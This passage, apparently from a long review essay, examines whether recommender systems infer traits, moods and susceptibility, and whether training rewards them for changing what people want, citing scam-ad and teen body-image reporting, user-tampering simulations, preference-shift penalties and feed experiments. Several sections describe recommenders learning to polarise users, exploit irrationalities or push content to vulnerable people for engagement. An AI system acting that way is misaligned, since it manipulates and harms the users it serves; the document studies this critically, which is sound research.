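Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the introverted audience buys cosmetics at a rate of 20 purchases per 100,000 viewers, whichever ad they see, and the other half at a rate of 5. Facebook's system shows the introverted ad mostly to the keener buyers (70% of its viewers) and the extraverted ad mostly to the others (also 70%). The introverted ad then gets 15.5 purchases per 100,000 viewers and the extraverted ad gets 9.5. The matching ad looks 1.6 times as effective, although the wording made no difference. If the system also showed the extraverted ad mostly to the keener buyers in the extraverted audience, the experiment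 would show a matching effect that was due entirely to delivery.

This is a serious objection, because Ali, Korolova and colleagues later showed that Facebook's system steers ads by their pictures even when no viewer can see the picture. Matz and colleagues found that the effect remained after they controlled for age, the most obvious difference between viewers, but this does not account for differences in shopping habits. In their crossword campaign, the matching ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the mismatched ad reached 8,926. An even random split would be unlikely to produce that gap, though unequal budgets could explain it.

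*New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) makes the same criticism of the testing tools that platforms offer advertisers, arguing that because the platform sends different ads to different kinds of people, the tests can't separate the effect of an ad from the effect of targeting. A researcher quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims* says that without random assignment, a test can't establish that one version works better than another.

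Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written iPhone ads as more effective when the ads matched their openness or extraversion. For the ad aimed at extraverts, people would pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation of extraversion. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people, and then another 804, rated ten real political ads from Facebook. They found ads more persuasive when the ads were closer to their own level of openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that telling people about the targeting does not remove the effect. Survey answers are weaker evidence than purchases or votes, but together these studies make it plausible that matching an ad's wording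 to personality has some effect.

This evidence doesn't show that an ad ranker has learned to detect personality. In the Facebook campaigns, the researchers supplied the link between Likes and traits, and the surveys didn't involve a ranker. If Eckles and colleagues are right, part of the measured effect came from Facebook's system matching ads to people by itself. The system could have matched them by a taste for cosmetics or crosswords just as well as by extraversion or openness.

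### Mood within a session

Mood raises a different problem because it changes within hours. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) distinguishes attitudes, emotions and moods, which are often confused. An attitude is a stable evaluation, such as liking jazz. An emotion is a brief, intense response to something in particular. A mood, such as gloominess or irritability, is more diffuse and lasts longer. Every recommender captures attitudes in some form, because records of likes and purchases contain them.

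A vector that averages over months is poorly suited to capturing mood. Kosinski and colleagues reported their lowest correlation, 0.17, for life satisfaction. They suggest that passing moods affect the questionnaire score, while Likes build up too slowly to reflect them. Kozaczuk and colleagues also used a fixed snapshot of each person in their autoencoder work, and left changes over time for later research. Models that recompute a person's vector after every action, such as SASRec, are much better candidates for capturing mood.

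Suppose a listener is in a low mood in 20% of sessions. In those sessions, 50% of the songs they play are sad, compared with 20% in other sessions. At the start of a session, the probability that the first song will be sad is 26%. After three sad songs in a row, the probability that this is a low-mood session rises from 20% to about 80%, and the probability that the next song will be sad rises to 44%. Training a model to predict the next song rewards this adjustment. Skipping, slow scrolling and late-night use could carry similar information.

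But the model can do this without representing mood, just by learning that sad songs tend to follow sad songs. The same three songs might come from someone who is grieving or from someone who put on a quiet playlist for a dinner party, and training doesn't reward the model for telling these listeners apart unless they later behave differently. The calculation also treats the songs as three separate pieces of evidence, but if the listener made one decision to play a sad album, three songs provide little more evidence than one.

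Many systems are designed to detect mood. Hasan and Bunescu review systems that infer a person's mood from behaviour, context and past interactions, and then recommend accordingly. These are explicit classifiers, like YouTube's age model. They show that designers think behaviour carries usable information about mood, but not that a ranking model trained on clicks or watch time learns to detect mood without being designed to.

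A person's mood plausibly affects their feed, since people play different things when they are sad and the system responds to what they play, but it is unknown whether the system represents the mood itself. To test this, researchers could ask people how they feel at random moments, fit a probe to the vectors the recommender was using at those moments, and check whether it predicts mood better than the time of day and the last few items do. They would have to compare each person's own good and bad days, because otherwise the probe might only separate generally cheerful people from generally gloomy ones. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a large platform's vectors.

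### Susceptibility is a difference between two probabilities

A person's susceptibility to an ad is how much the ad changes what they do:

susceptibility = P(acts, if shown the ad) − P(acts, if not shown it)

The definition also applies to posts and videos, where the action might be staying on the app for another half hour. Susceptibility is easy to confuse with being likely to respond, but the most susceptible people may not be the ones most likely to respond. Here are three invented customers of a shoe shop.

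| Person | Clicks, if shown | Buys, if shown | Buys, if not shown | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 8% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| Undecided shopper | 3% | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Person tired of the brand | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | −0.5 points |

A click predictor ranks the regular customer first, and so does a predictor of purchases among people who saw the ad. If the shop shows the ad to 1,000 regular customers, it will record 100 purchases, 95 of which would have happened without the ad. If it shows the ad to 1,000 undecided shoppers, it will record 40 purchases, 30 of which the ad caused. A system trained to maximise recorded purchases therefore targets the regular customers, while one trained to maximise incremental sales, meaning purchases the ad caused, targets the undecided shoppers.

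An ordinary log of shown ads doesn't record how much an ad changed each person's behavior. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't won't isolate its effect either, because the ranker chose who saw it by predicting who would respond. Companies usually address this by withholding the ad from a random group. They can then train one model to predict responses among people who were eligible for the ad and another among the group without it, and subtract the second prediction from the first. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the result is an estimate based on similar people.

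Measuring susceptibility takes large experiments. To detect that an ad raises the purchase rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, an experiment needs about 163,000 people in each group. It needs about four times as many to detect that the ad works 0.1 percentage points better on one half of the population than on the other. A platform with billions of users can run experiments this large for broad types of people, and its login system lets it withhold the ad from the control group on every device. Estimating susceptibility for each individual is much harder, whereas every ad shown provides training data for a click predictor.

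A company that trains only on clicks is not estimating susceptibility to buying, even if it predicts clicks very well. If it trains on incremental effects, it has built a system to find the people it can influence, and that can change which policy is best for the system.

The distinction nearly disappears when a person would almost never do something without the ad, because the second probability is then close to zero and the first is almost the same as the susceptibility. This is roughly true of obscure new products and scams.

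### Scam ads

In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, reproduced in full by The Pulitzer Prizes, based on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because the ad system tries to match ads to a person's interests. One document from December 2024 estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

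This follows from the auction, because a click on a fake investment ad raises the predicted chance of a click on the next one, which raises that ad's score. The ranker doesn't need a direction for gullibility, since an interest in quick profits would have the same effect. But few people would send money to a particular fraudster they had never heard of, so a model that accurately predicts who will respond to such ads also comes close to predicting whom they can harm. The match is imperfect because clicking is only the first step towards losing money.

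Meta's penalty for suspected scam ads can protect most users while still showing the ads to the people they are most likely to work on. The company bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charges suspected scammers more to win an auction, a policy known in the documents as "penalty bids". Suppose an ad needs a score of 3 cents to win a slot, and a suspected scam ad bids $1 per click. If most people have a 4% predicted chance of clicking and some have 8%, the ad scores 4 cents for the first group and 8 cents for the second, so it reaches both. A penalty that halves the scores leaves 2 cents and 4 cents, so the ad reaches only the second group. Real auctions have no fixed winning score, but the tendency would be the same.

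Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view" of its approach to fraud. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, and that tests of the penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. These statements don't contradict the claim that people who click on scam ads see more of them. The documents support that claim, but Reuters did not report how many more scam ads those people see.

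### Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies

Another internal Meta study comes closer to measuring both a psychological state and a feed in the same people. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a reprint of a 2025 Reuters story, describes the research. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then classified by hand a sample of the posts those teenagers saw over three months.

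For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. This category includes prominent display of certain body parts, explicit judgement of body types and content about disordered eating. The dissatisfied teenagers were 19% of the sample but, if both groups looked at the same number of posts, accounted for about 43% of views of this material. Provocative content in general, including posts about risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% of their feeds, compared with 13.6% for the rest.

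According to the study, "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings", and teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts. The posts may also have made them feel bad, which is hard to rule out because the survey asked about feelings after using Instagram. Gender or age could also contribute if one group both follows more fashion accounts and worries more about appearance.

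Stone said the research shows Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. Stone also said that since July 2025 the company had halved the age-restricted content it shows to teenagers. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, drew a stronger conclusion, saying the study supports the idea that Instagram profiles "teens with psychological vulnerabilities" and feeds them more harmful content.

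The data are compatible with a profile of vulnerability, but can be explained without one. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study, so a rule that selected posts labeled as sensitive is unlikely to have caused the difference. The teenagers' own choices of accounts and searches could have produced it, and so could a ranker that had learned to show similar posts to people who linger on them. In the second case, the system would be acting on an interest in bodies that happens to go with distress, and the teenager's experience might be just as bad.

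Meta already has the data for a sharper test. Instagram's ranker has information about how a teenager feels only through recorded behaviour. Among teenagers who had engaged equally with body-related posts, researchers could compare those who later reported feeling bad with those who did not. If the first group still received more such posts from accounts they didn't follow, the ranker would have to be responding to some other sign of their state, such as when they use the app or what else they pause on. If the difference disappeared, an ordinary model of interests would be enough to explain it.

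## When does a recommender gain by changing what people want?

A recommender can gain by changing what people want if training rewards the sum of their responses over time, because some wants are easier to satisfy than others. Whether it does gain depends on how people change, how far ahead the reward extends, and how well the system can predict who will change. If training rewards only the next response, the recommender gains nothing from changing what someone will want next week.

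### Ten rounds with one type of item

Suppose a recommender shows each person one item per round for ten rounds and must use the same type of item throughout. People click neutral items half the time, so showing those yields an expected 5.0 clicks per person. A provocative item starts with a 0.3 chance of a click. Half the people are susceptible, and for them each showing raises the chance of a click on the next one by 0.1, up to 0.9. For everyone else the chance stays at 0.3.

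| Expected clicks over ten rounds | Susceptible people | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral item for everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Provocative item for everyone | 6.9 | 3.0 | 4.95 |
| Provocative item for susceptible people only | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.95 |

One-step training compares 0.5 for the neutral item with 0.3 for the provocative one, so it chooses the neutral item for everyone. Long-horizon training compares total clicks, so it favours the provocative item for susceptible people. But if the system can't tell who is susceptible, the provocative item averages 4.95 clicks and the neutral item still does better. If the system can tell, it averages 5.95 clicks by choosing an item for each person. The people and the reward are the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the latent user model.

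The user vectors don't have to separate the two groups well, because the provocative item increases clicks in any group where more than about 51% of people are susceptible. If the vectors sorted people into one group that was 60% susceptible and another that was 40%, the system would get 5.34 clicks per person in the first group by showing them the provocative item. These numbers are close to the threshold, though, and if the provocative item drew fewer clicks, the vectors would have to separate people more accurately.

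A system that can switch between items could also find out who is susceptible by testing people's responses. One rule is to show everyone the provocative item seven times, then switch anyone with fewer than three clicks to the neutral item. This averages about 5.10 clicks, slightly better than showing everyone the neutral item. The rule loses most of the possible gain because it shows the provocative item seven times even to people who never come to like it. Over hundreds of rounds, the clicks lost during testing would matter much less.

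Long-horizon systems also differ in how much weight they give later rewards. Many discount them, so that a click k rounds from now counts γᵏ times as much as a click now, with γ between 0 and 1. One-step training sets γ to 0. In the example, the neutral item earns a higher discounted total reward, even with susceptible people, unless γ is above about 0.71.

One-step training doesn't rule out change either. If a susceptible person happens to see the provocative item three times, perhaps because friends share it, the chance of a click reaches 0.6. A one-step system will then show the item every time and raise the chance to 0.9, reinforcing the change even though its training doesn't reward it for changing what people want.

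This arithmetic doesn't show that the change is bad. A music app that gave someone a taste for opera could produce the same numbers, and the listener might be grateful.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define the problem formally in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions with the highest expected sum of rewards, and they ask what such a system can gain by influencing its user.

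A recommender's record of a person is incomplete. For example, Alice and Bob might click the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics. A correct model therefore needs a variable for the interests behind the clicks, and recommendations can affect those interests.

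They draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through facts about the world, to its rewards. Two kinds of path matter here:

recommendation → recorded response → reward

recommendation → the person's interests → later response → later reward

Designers want the system to use the first path. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can also raise its expected reward through the second. The system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests.

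The second definition doesn't refer to intentions, so it can be applied to a ranking network. It is also very broad. It would cover the opera recommendation, as well as holding back a video because it might permanently put someone off a subject. A system can therefore exploit user tampering and still serve people well, so showing that the tampering is harmful requires a separate argument.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a system would learn to do it. Their simulated recommender shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 0.75. This rule simplifies a finding from social media research.

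The recommender learned its strategy through Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their response to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. By then they had become more interested in left-wing articles, which it showed them for the rest of the session. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It gave the centrist user centrist articles because that user's interests could not be shifted. The strategy generalized to users who were not included in training.

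This recommender had no user vector. It kept only six counts, the recommendations and clicks for each source, so it could learn about the user only by trying different sources. A platform with a good latent user model could skip much of that first phase.

A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training converged on tampering even though a roughly equal alternative existed. But the crude policy also causes some polarisation, since about a third of its random recommendations to a left-wing user come from the right-wing source. So we can't tell from this comparison how much reward a system would lose by leaving people's interests alone.

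They chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, unlike the deep-learning version that large systems would need. The experiment is good evidence about which policy is best in this small world, but much weaker evidence that a large system would find the equivalent in a real one. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extended the idea to designers who reward a shift on purpose, training simulated agents to polarise or depolarise users. Sparr says the thesis does not aim to prove that such tampering is happening now.

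### Estimating a shift before launch

A company would ideally know how a new recommender will change people's preferences before anyone uses it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from existing logs.

They first train a network, similar in design to BERT4Rec, to predict which item a person will choose next from those on offer. The network must base its prediction on an estimate of the person's current preferences. To test a new recommender, they have it offer items to a person simulated by the network. They sample a choice from the network's predictions, add it to the person's history and repeat. The network's successive estimates show how the simulated person's preferences change.

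Deciding which changes are unwanted is harder. Carroll and colleagues choose two baselines they are willing to call safe and penalise departures from them. One is the person's initial preferences, and the other is how those preferences would develop under a random feed, a stand-in for natural change. For each item a person chooses under the new recommender, they calculate its value under the person's actual preferences and under each baseline. An item that the person values only because their preferences were altered gets a low score under the baselines.

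Tests of the method used simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. Some preferences made users more predictable, and so easier to engage. The table gives total scores over a session.

| Training | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
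| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training got the most engagement by moving users to one region of preference space. By the end, users were choosing things that their earlier selves would, on balance, not have valued at all. One-step training moved them in the same direction but less far, as the ten-round example suggests.

The penalty prevented most of this. The high sum in the last row is weak evidence for that, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The plots are better evidence, because they show users' preferences staying much closer to the two baselines. Engagement was 30% lower with the penalty (5.28 against 7.49), a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would. Compared with one-step training, which most companies use, the loss is only about 8%.

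These figures come from training and scoring with access to the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's sum, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company using the method could therefore underestimate the shift caused by an unpenalised system, the kind it most needs to detect.

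The random-feed baseline is also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and penalising departures from it would count against a recommender that helped someone discover opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes.

### How long-run tests can reward a shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why sticking to one-step training may not be enough for a company to avoid all this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the distribution of its own inputs, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some users away.

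They distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn the behaviour, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. One-step training is supposed to keep the incentive to change people hidden.

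Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but a full point less in the next, so always cooperating earns more than always defecting. One-step training should still favour defecting every time, and in the basic setup it did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own training still pushed it towards defecting, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and got copied. In a separate test without any outer loop, a one-step form of Q-learning also settled on cooperating in three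 of five runs because its previous and current moves were correlated, so even one-step training does not guarantee that a learner will defect.

They found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender, where showing a story increased interest in its topic and satisfied users came back more often. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner and users' interests changed faster and further. At the same accuracy, learners with the outer loop caused more change than those without it if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

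One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up immediate reward to change its users, it then moves to another copy and a different learner gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the baseline level, except in some runs with small populations. It did not work well in the news recommender.

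Companies have their own outer loop in A/B tests, where they give two versions of a recommender to two random groups of users and usually launch the one with better results. Suppose version A shows everyone the neutral item from the ten-round example, while version B, because of a quirk in its training, shows susceptible people the provocative one. Among those people, B is behind for the first four rounds, level after five and ahead from the sixth. The company would reject B after a short test but launch it after a long one, even if nobody there had ever thought about changing users' preferences.

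Tests of this length are routine at Pinterest. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes three- to four-week tests that track measures such as weekly active users. In one case, a penalty for posts that people open and quickly abandon improved the home feed's overall results. But longer measurement showed worse retention among less active users, so the team redesigned the penalty. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group, judged partly on whether people returned to posts they had saved.

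The analogy between A/B testing and population-based training is limited. Population-based training copies a learner's weights many times over, whereas an A/B test usually chooses between two designs that engineers proposed, so selection has much less variation to act on. A version can also improve retention by being more useful, and the test can't distinguish that from changing what people want. Companies could imitate context swapping by moving each user to a different version every day, but then they could no longer measure which version brings people back.

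### Exploiting people without changing them

A recommender can also do harm without changing what people want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only a person's values has to offer something they value to get what it wants, while one that knows only their irrationalities can get it without giving anything in return.

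In their model, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. The chance of that is

P(watches to the end) = e^(−R² − I²)

where R is the distance between the video and the person's preferences, and I is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on this person. The value to the person is 10 − 100R², where zero means doing something else instead. Tricks add nothing to it.

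A person has a 70% chance of finishing a video with R² = 0.05 and I² = 0.30, and the same chance of finishing one with the numbers reversed. The first is worth +5 to them and the second −20. A log of completed views doesn't distinguish these cases, so a user vector learned from it would contain both kinds of match without marking which is which. Gorman and Armstrong make the general point that behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationalities. Separating them also requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

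When the recommender had information about both people's preferences and their weaknesses, people finished about 77% of its videos and ended up 2.4 points worse off per video. When a recommender always chose the video the person would most prefer, people finished only 46% of its videos but ended up about 3 points better off. Among the systems that maximised completed views, the one that started with information about only the preferences did the least harm.

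That advantage faded as this system learned from what people finished. It learned their weaknesses too, and every view-maximising system converged on the same −2.4. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that stops learning. For one that keeps learning from clicks, the objective matters more than the knowledge it starts with. The model also assumes that tricks are worthless to the viewer, though some people like cliffhangers.

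All of these recommenders choose greedily, one video at a time, so the model describes a harm that one-step training would not prevent. The model also assumes that people's preferences never change, so it isn't evidence of preference shift.

### Which live systems reward later responses?

Sceptics can object that most real rankers are trained to predict and do not plan, and this is largely right. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *RecoMind* that large recommenders commonly use supervised learning that prioritises immediate feedback, and that live use of reinforcement learning remains scarce. Even systems that use reinforcement learning may not pursue long-term reward. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that systems such as OneRec use it to match a ranking model's scores instead.

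YouTube is the clearest exception. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes YouTube's ranker at the time as "myopic" and reports a live experiment in which the ranker used an estimate of long-term engagement instead of predicted immediate engagement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists other live YouTube experiments from 2019, in which the largest gain from a reinforcement-learning method was 0.85% more viewing time.

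YouTube then went further with the system that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe. It launched on the page where people watch videos, followed by the home page and Shorts. For each video, the system estimates the chance of a click, the chance that the person leaves the page, and the "lift", meaning how much more future reward to expect if the person clicks than if they leave. It ranks videos by

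score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

In a hypothetical example, one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance that the person leaves, and a lift of 4, so it scores 2.0. Another has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance that the person leaves, and a lift of 2, so it scores 1.6. The first video ranks higher even though people are half as likely to click it.

This is long-horizon training in live use, so the incentive in the ten-round example is present wherever a video makes later ones more rewarding. Several features limit this incentive. The reward reflects how satisfied people are with what they watch, not clicks alone. The system trains on the past few days of viewing, so its own training would miss changes that take months. It is also small, with around 10,000 parameters, and learns about people mostly through the predictions of larger models. The first version improved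 YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and a later addition improved it by 0.66%.

Ben Ayed and colleagues tested a different design on a video platform. They trained a new policy to maximise reward over whole sessions, using the existing one-step predictor as a simulated user, and then tested the policy on real people. The number of videos watched for more than ten seconds was 15.81% higher than with one-step recommendation.

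Their method shows how a one-step model can be used for long-horizon training. A predictor that takes recent history as an input contains information about how people's responses depend on what they have just seen. Running it forward turns it into a simulator, which a policy can search for sequences that score well. Some of those sequences may not work on real people, because the predictor learned from correlations. For example, people who have just watched several angry videos may click the next one because they were angry to begin with.

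Pinterest's system falls somewhere in between. It uses supervised learning, but some of its predictions are about what a person will do later in the session, such as saving or downloading posts, with later actions counting for less. Although the system is a predictor, its ranking rewards later responses, so it may still gain by changing what people want. Wang and colleagues also tested a reward for getting people to engage with subjects outside their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. This may be a small, intended shift in preferences, or the system may have found interests those people already had.

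### The assumptions behind the simulations

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the result of any simulation of preference shift depends largely on its rule for how preferences change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers either borrow such rules from earlier work, for example on how opinions spread, or learn them from data.

The borrowed rules for how preferences change don't agree. In the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, showing people a topic always makes them more interested in it, but in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, showing left-wing users right-wing articles makes them more interested in left-wing ones. A policy that learned to manipulate people under one rule would fail under the other. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change what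 people want, and that not every real setting will have this property.

The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose each showing of the provocative item raised the chance of a click by 0.001 instead of 0.1. The item would need about 400 showings to make up for its poor start, so a system that plans only to the end of a session would never gain from showing it. Discounting shortens the horizon further. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9 for a music feed, so a like 50 tracks later counts about 0.5% as much as a like now.

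A recommender that would gain by changing what people want may never get a clear enough signal to learn to do it. Wang and colleagues explain that data on whether people return are sparse and delayed, and that it is hard to credit a return to any particular recommendation. Simulations cannot show how large these effects are in real people, so measuring them requires field experiments.

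## Have deployed recommenders been shown to change what people want?

Experiments have shown that recommenders change what people watch, whom they follow and, on one platform, some of their political opinions. No published experiment seems to have shown a live recommender changing what people want and gaining engagement as a result.

To show that a deployed recommender changed what people want, researchers would need to meet four requirements. First, they would have to assign the algorithm at random, because people who see different feeds also differ in other ways, as the teenagers in Meta's body-image study did. Second, they would have to measure wants outside the feed, with a survey or a choice from a fixed menu, because clicks depend on what the system offers. Third, they would have to measure again after the treatment ended, since a reaction that fades within a day isn't a new want. Fourth,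 they would need evidence that engagement rose because people had changed, since that rise is what long-horizon training rewards in the simulations. A shift that doesn't raise engagement may still matter a great deal to the person, but training would not favour it.

### Four explanations for the same clicks

Suppose a person's feed contains 100 videos a day, two of them about opera, and the person watches one of the two. Under a new recommender, the same person watches five opera videos a day. The recommender may have made them like opera more, but there are other explanations for the increase.

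A person may watch more opera videos than before without liking opera more. The feed may now contain ten opera videos, of which the person still watches half, so only their exposure has changed. They may have got into the habit of opening the app every night, and so watch more of everything. Or they may always have liked Verdi, while the old system offered only Wagner. If the new system offers five Verdi videos and they watch them all, it has better information about an old preference. Their preference has changed only if they now pick videos they would once have skipped.

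Offering both randomly assigned groups the same menu outside the app would help to show whether the recommender changed their preferences. The groups should choose differently if it did, and alike if it changed only their exposure, their habits or its own model of them.

The menu test is ambiguous for someone who had never heard opera before a recommender suggested it. They would not have picked Verdi before and would pick it now, so the test would count a changed preference. But you could equally say the recommender found a taste they already had. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so experiments on new tastes can do little to settle which is right.

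### The number on the screen

The oldest of these experiments tested a simpler influence, the predicted rating that some recommenders display next to an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, concluded that people anchor on this number and shift their own ratings towards it.

Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told some of them beforehand that a recommender expected them to rate it 1.5 out of 5, and told others 4.5. Both numbers were invented. On average, the first group rated the episode 2.78, the second rated it 3.48, and people who saw no prediction rated it 3.22.

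In the second experiment, with 197 people, the researchers moved a real recommender's predictions up or down by 1.5 stars, and people's ratings differed by about half a star between the two conditions. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added to or removed from the predictions.

The number probably influenced people when they were deciding what rating to give, rather than changing how much they enjoyed what they watched. Some people in the first experiment saw it only after the episode had finished, and their ratings were nearly as far apart, at 2.88 and 3.43. The effect shrank and was no longer significant when the researchers described the recommender as in an early stage of development.

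ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on later work, reports that recommendations affect how much people are willing to pay for an item as well as how they rate it. Willingness to pay is closer to a want than a rating is, and this finding is the nearest thing to evidence about shopping.

The shift in ratings also benefits the system, by raising its apparent accuracy rather than engagement. If the system predicts one star too many and the person's rating rises by 0.35 stars, the prediction looks wrong by only 0.65 stars. The biased rating then goes back into the training data. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that this makes a recommender look more accurate than it is.

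### Switching the ranking off, and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that these users spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes.

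In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw in their Facebook feeds from sources that shared their politics. This did not make people less polarised.

These null results are good evidence against the idea that people's political views depend on their current feed and would shift if it changed for a few months. They are weaker evidence about whether the feed shaped those views originally, because everyone in the chronological group had already been using the ranked feed. If the ranking had changed someone's mind in 2017, there is no particular reason why removing it in 2020 would change it back.

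In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 76% had been using the ranked feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching in both directions.

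Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the ranking on made political opinions more conservative. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The share with a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

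Switching the ranking off had no such effect. The estimated effect on the index was 0.017 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift from switching it on.

The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, these choices still affect what people see after they switch the ranking off. In a smaller group, Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been exposed to the ranking.

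This is the best evidence that a deployed ranking algorithm has changed what people think. One of the measures, which policy problems people want the government to prioritise, also captures what they want in the ordinary sense. But the researchers surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, so they did not test whether the new opinions outlasted the treatment. The null result for switching the algorithm off could mean that the opinions last, or that the ranking had never affected that group's opinions. The two groups had also chosen different feeds to begin with. Reweighting them to match on age, education and other recorded traits made little difference, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could help explain the different results.

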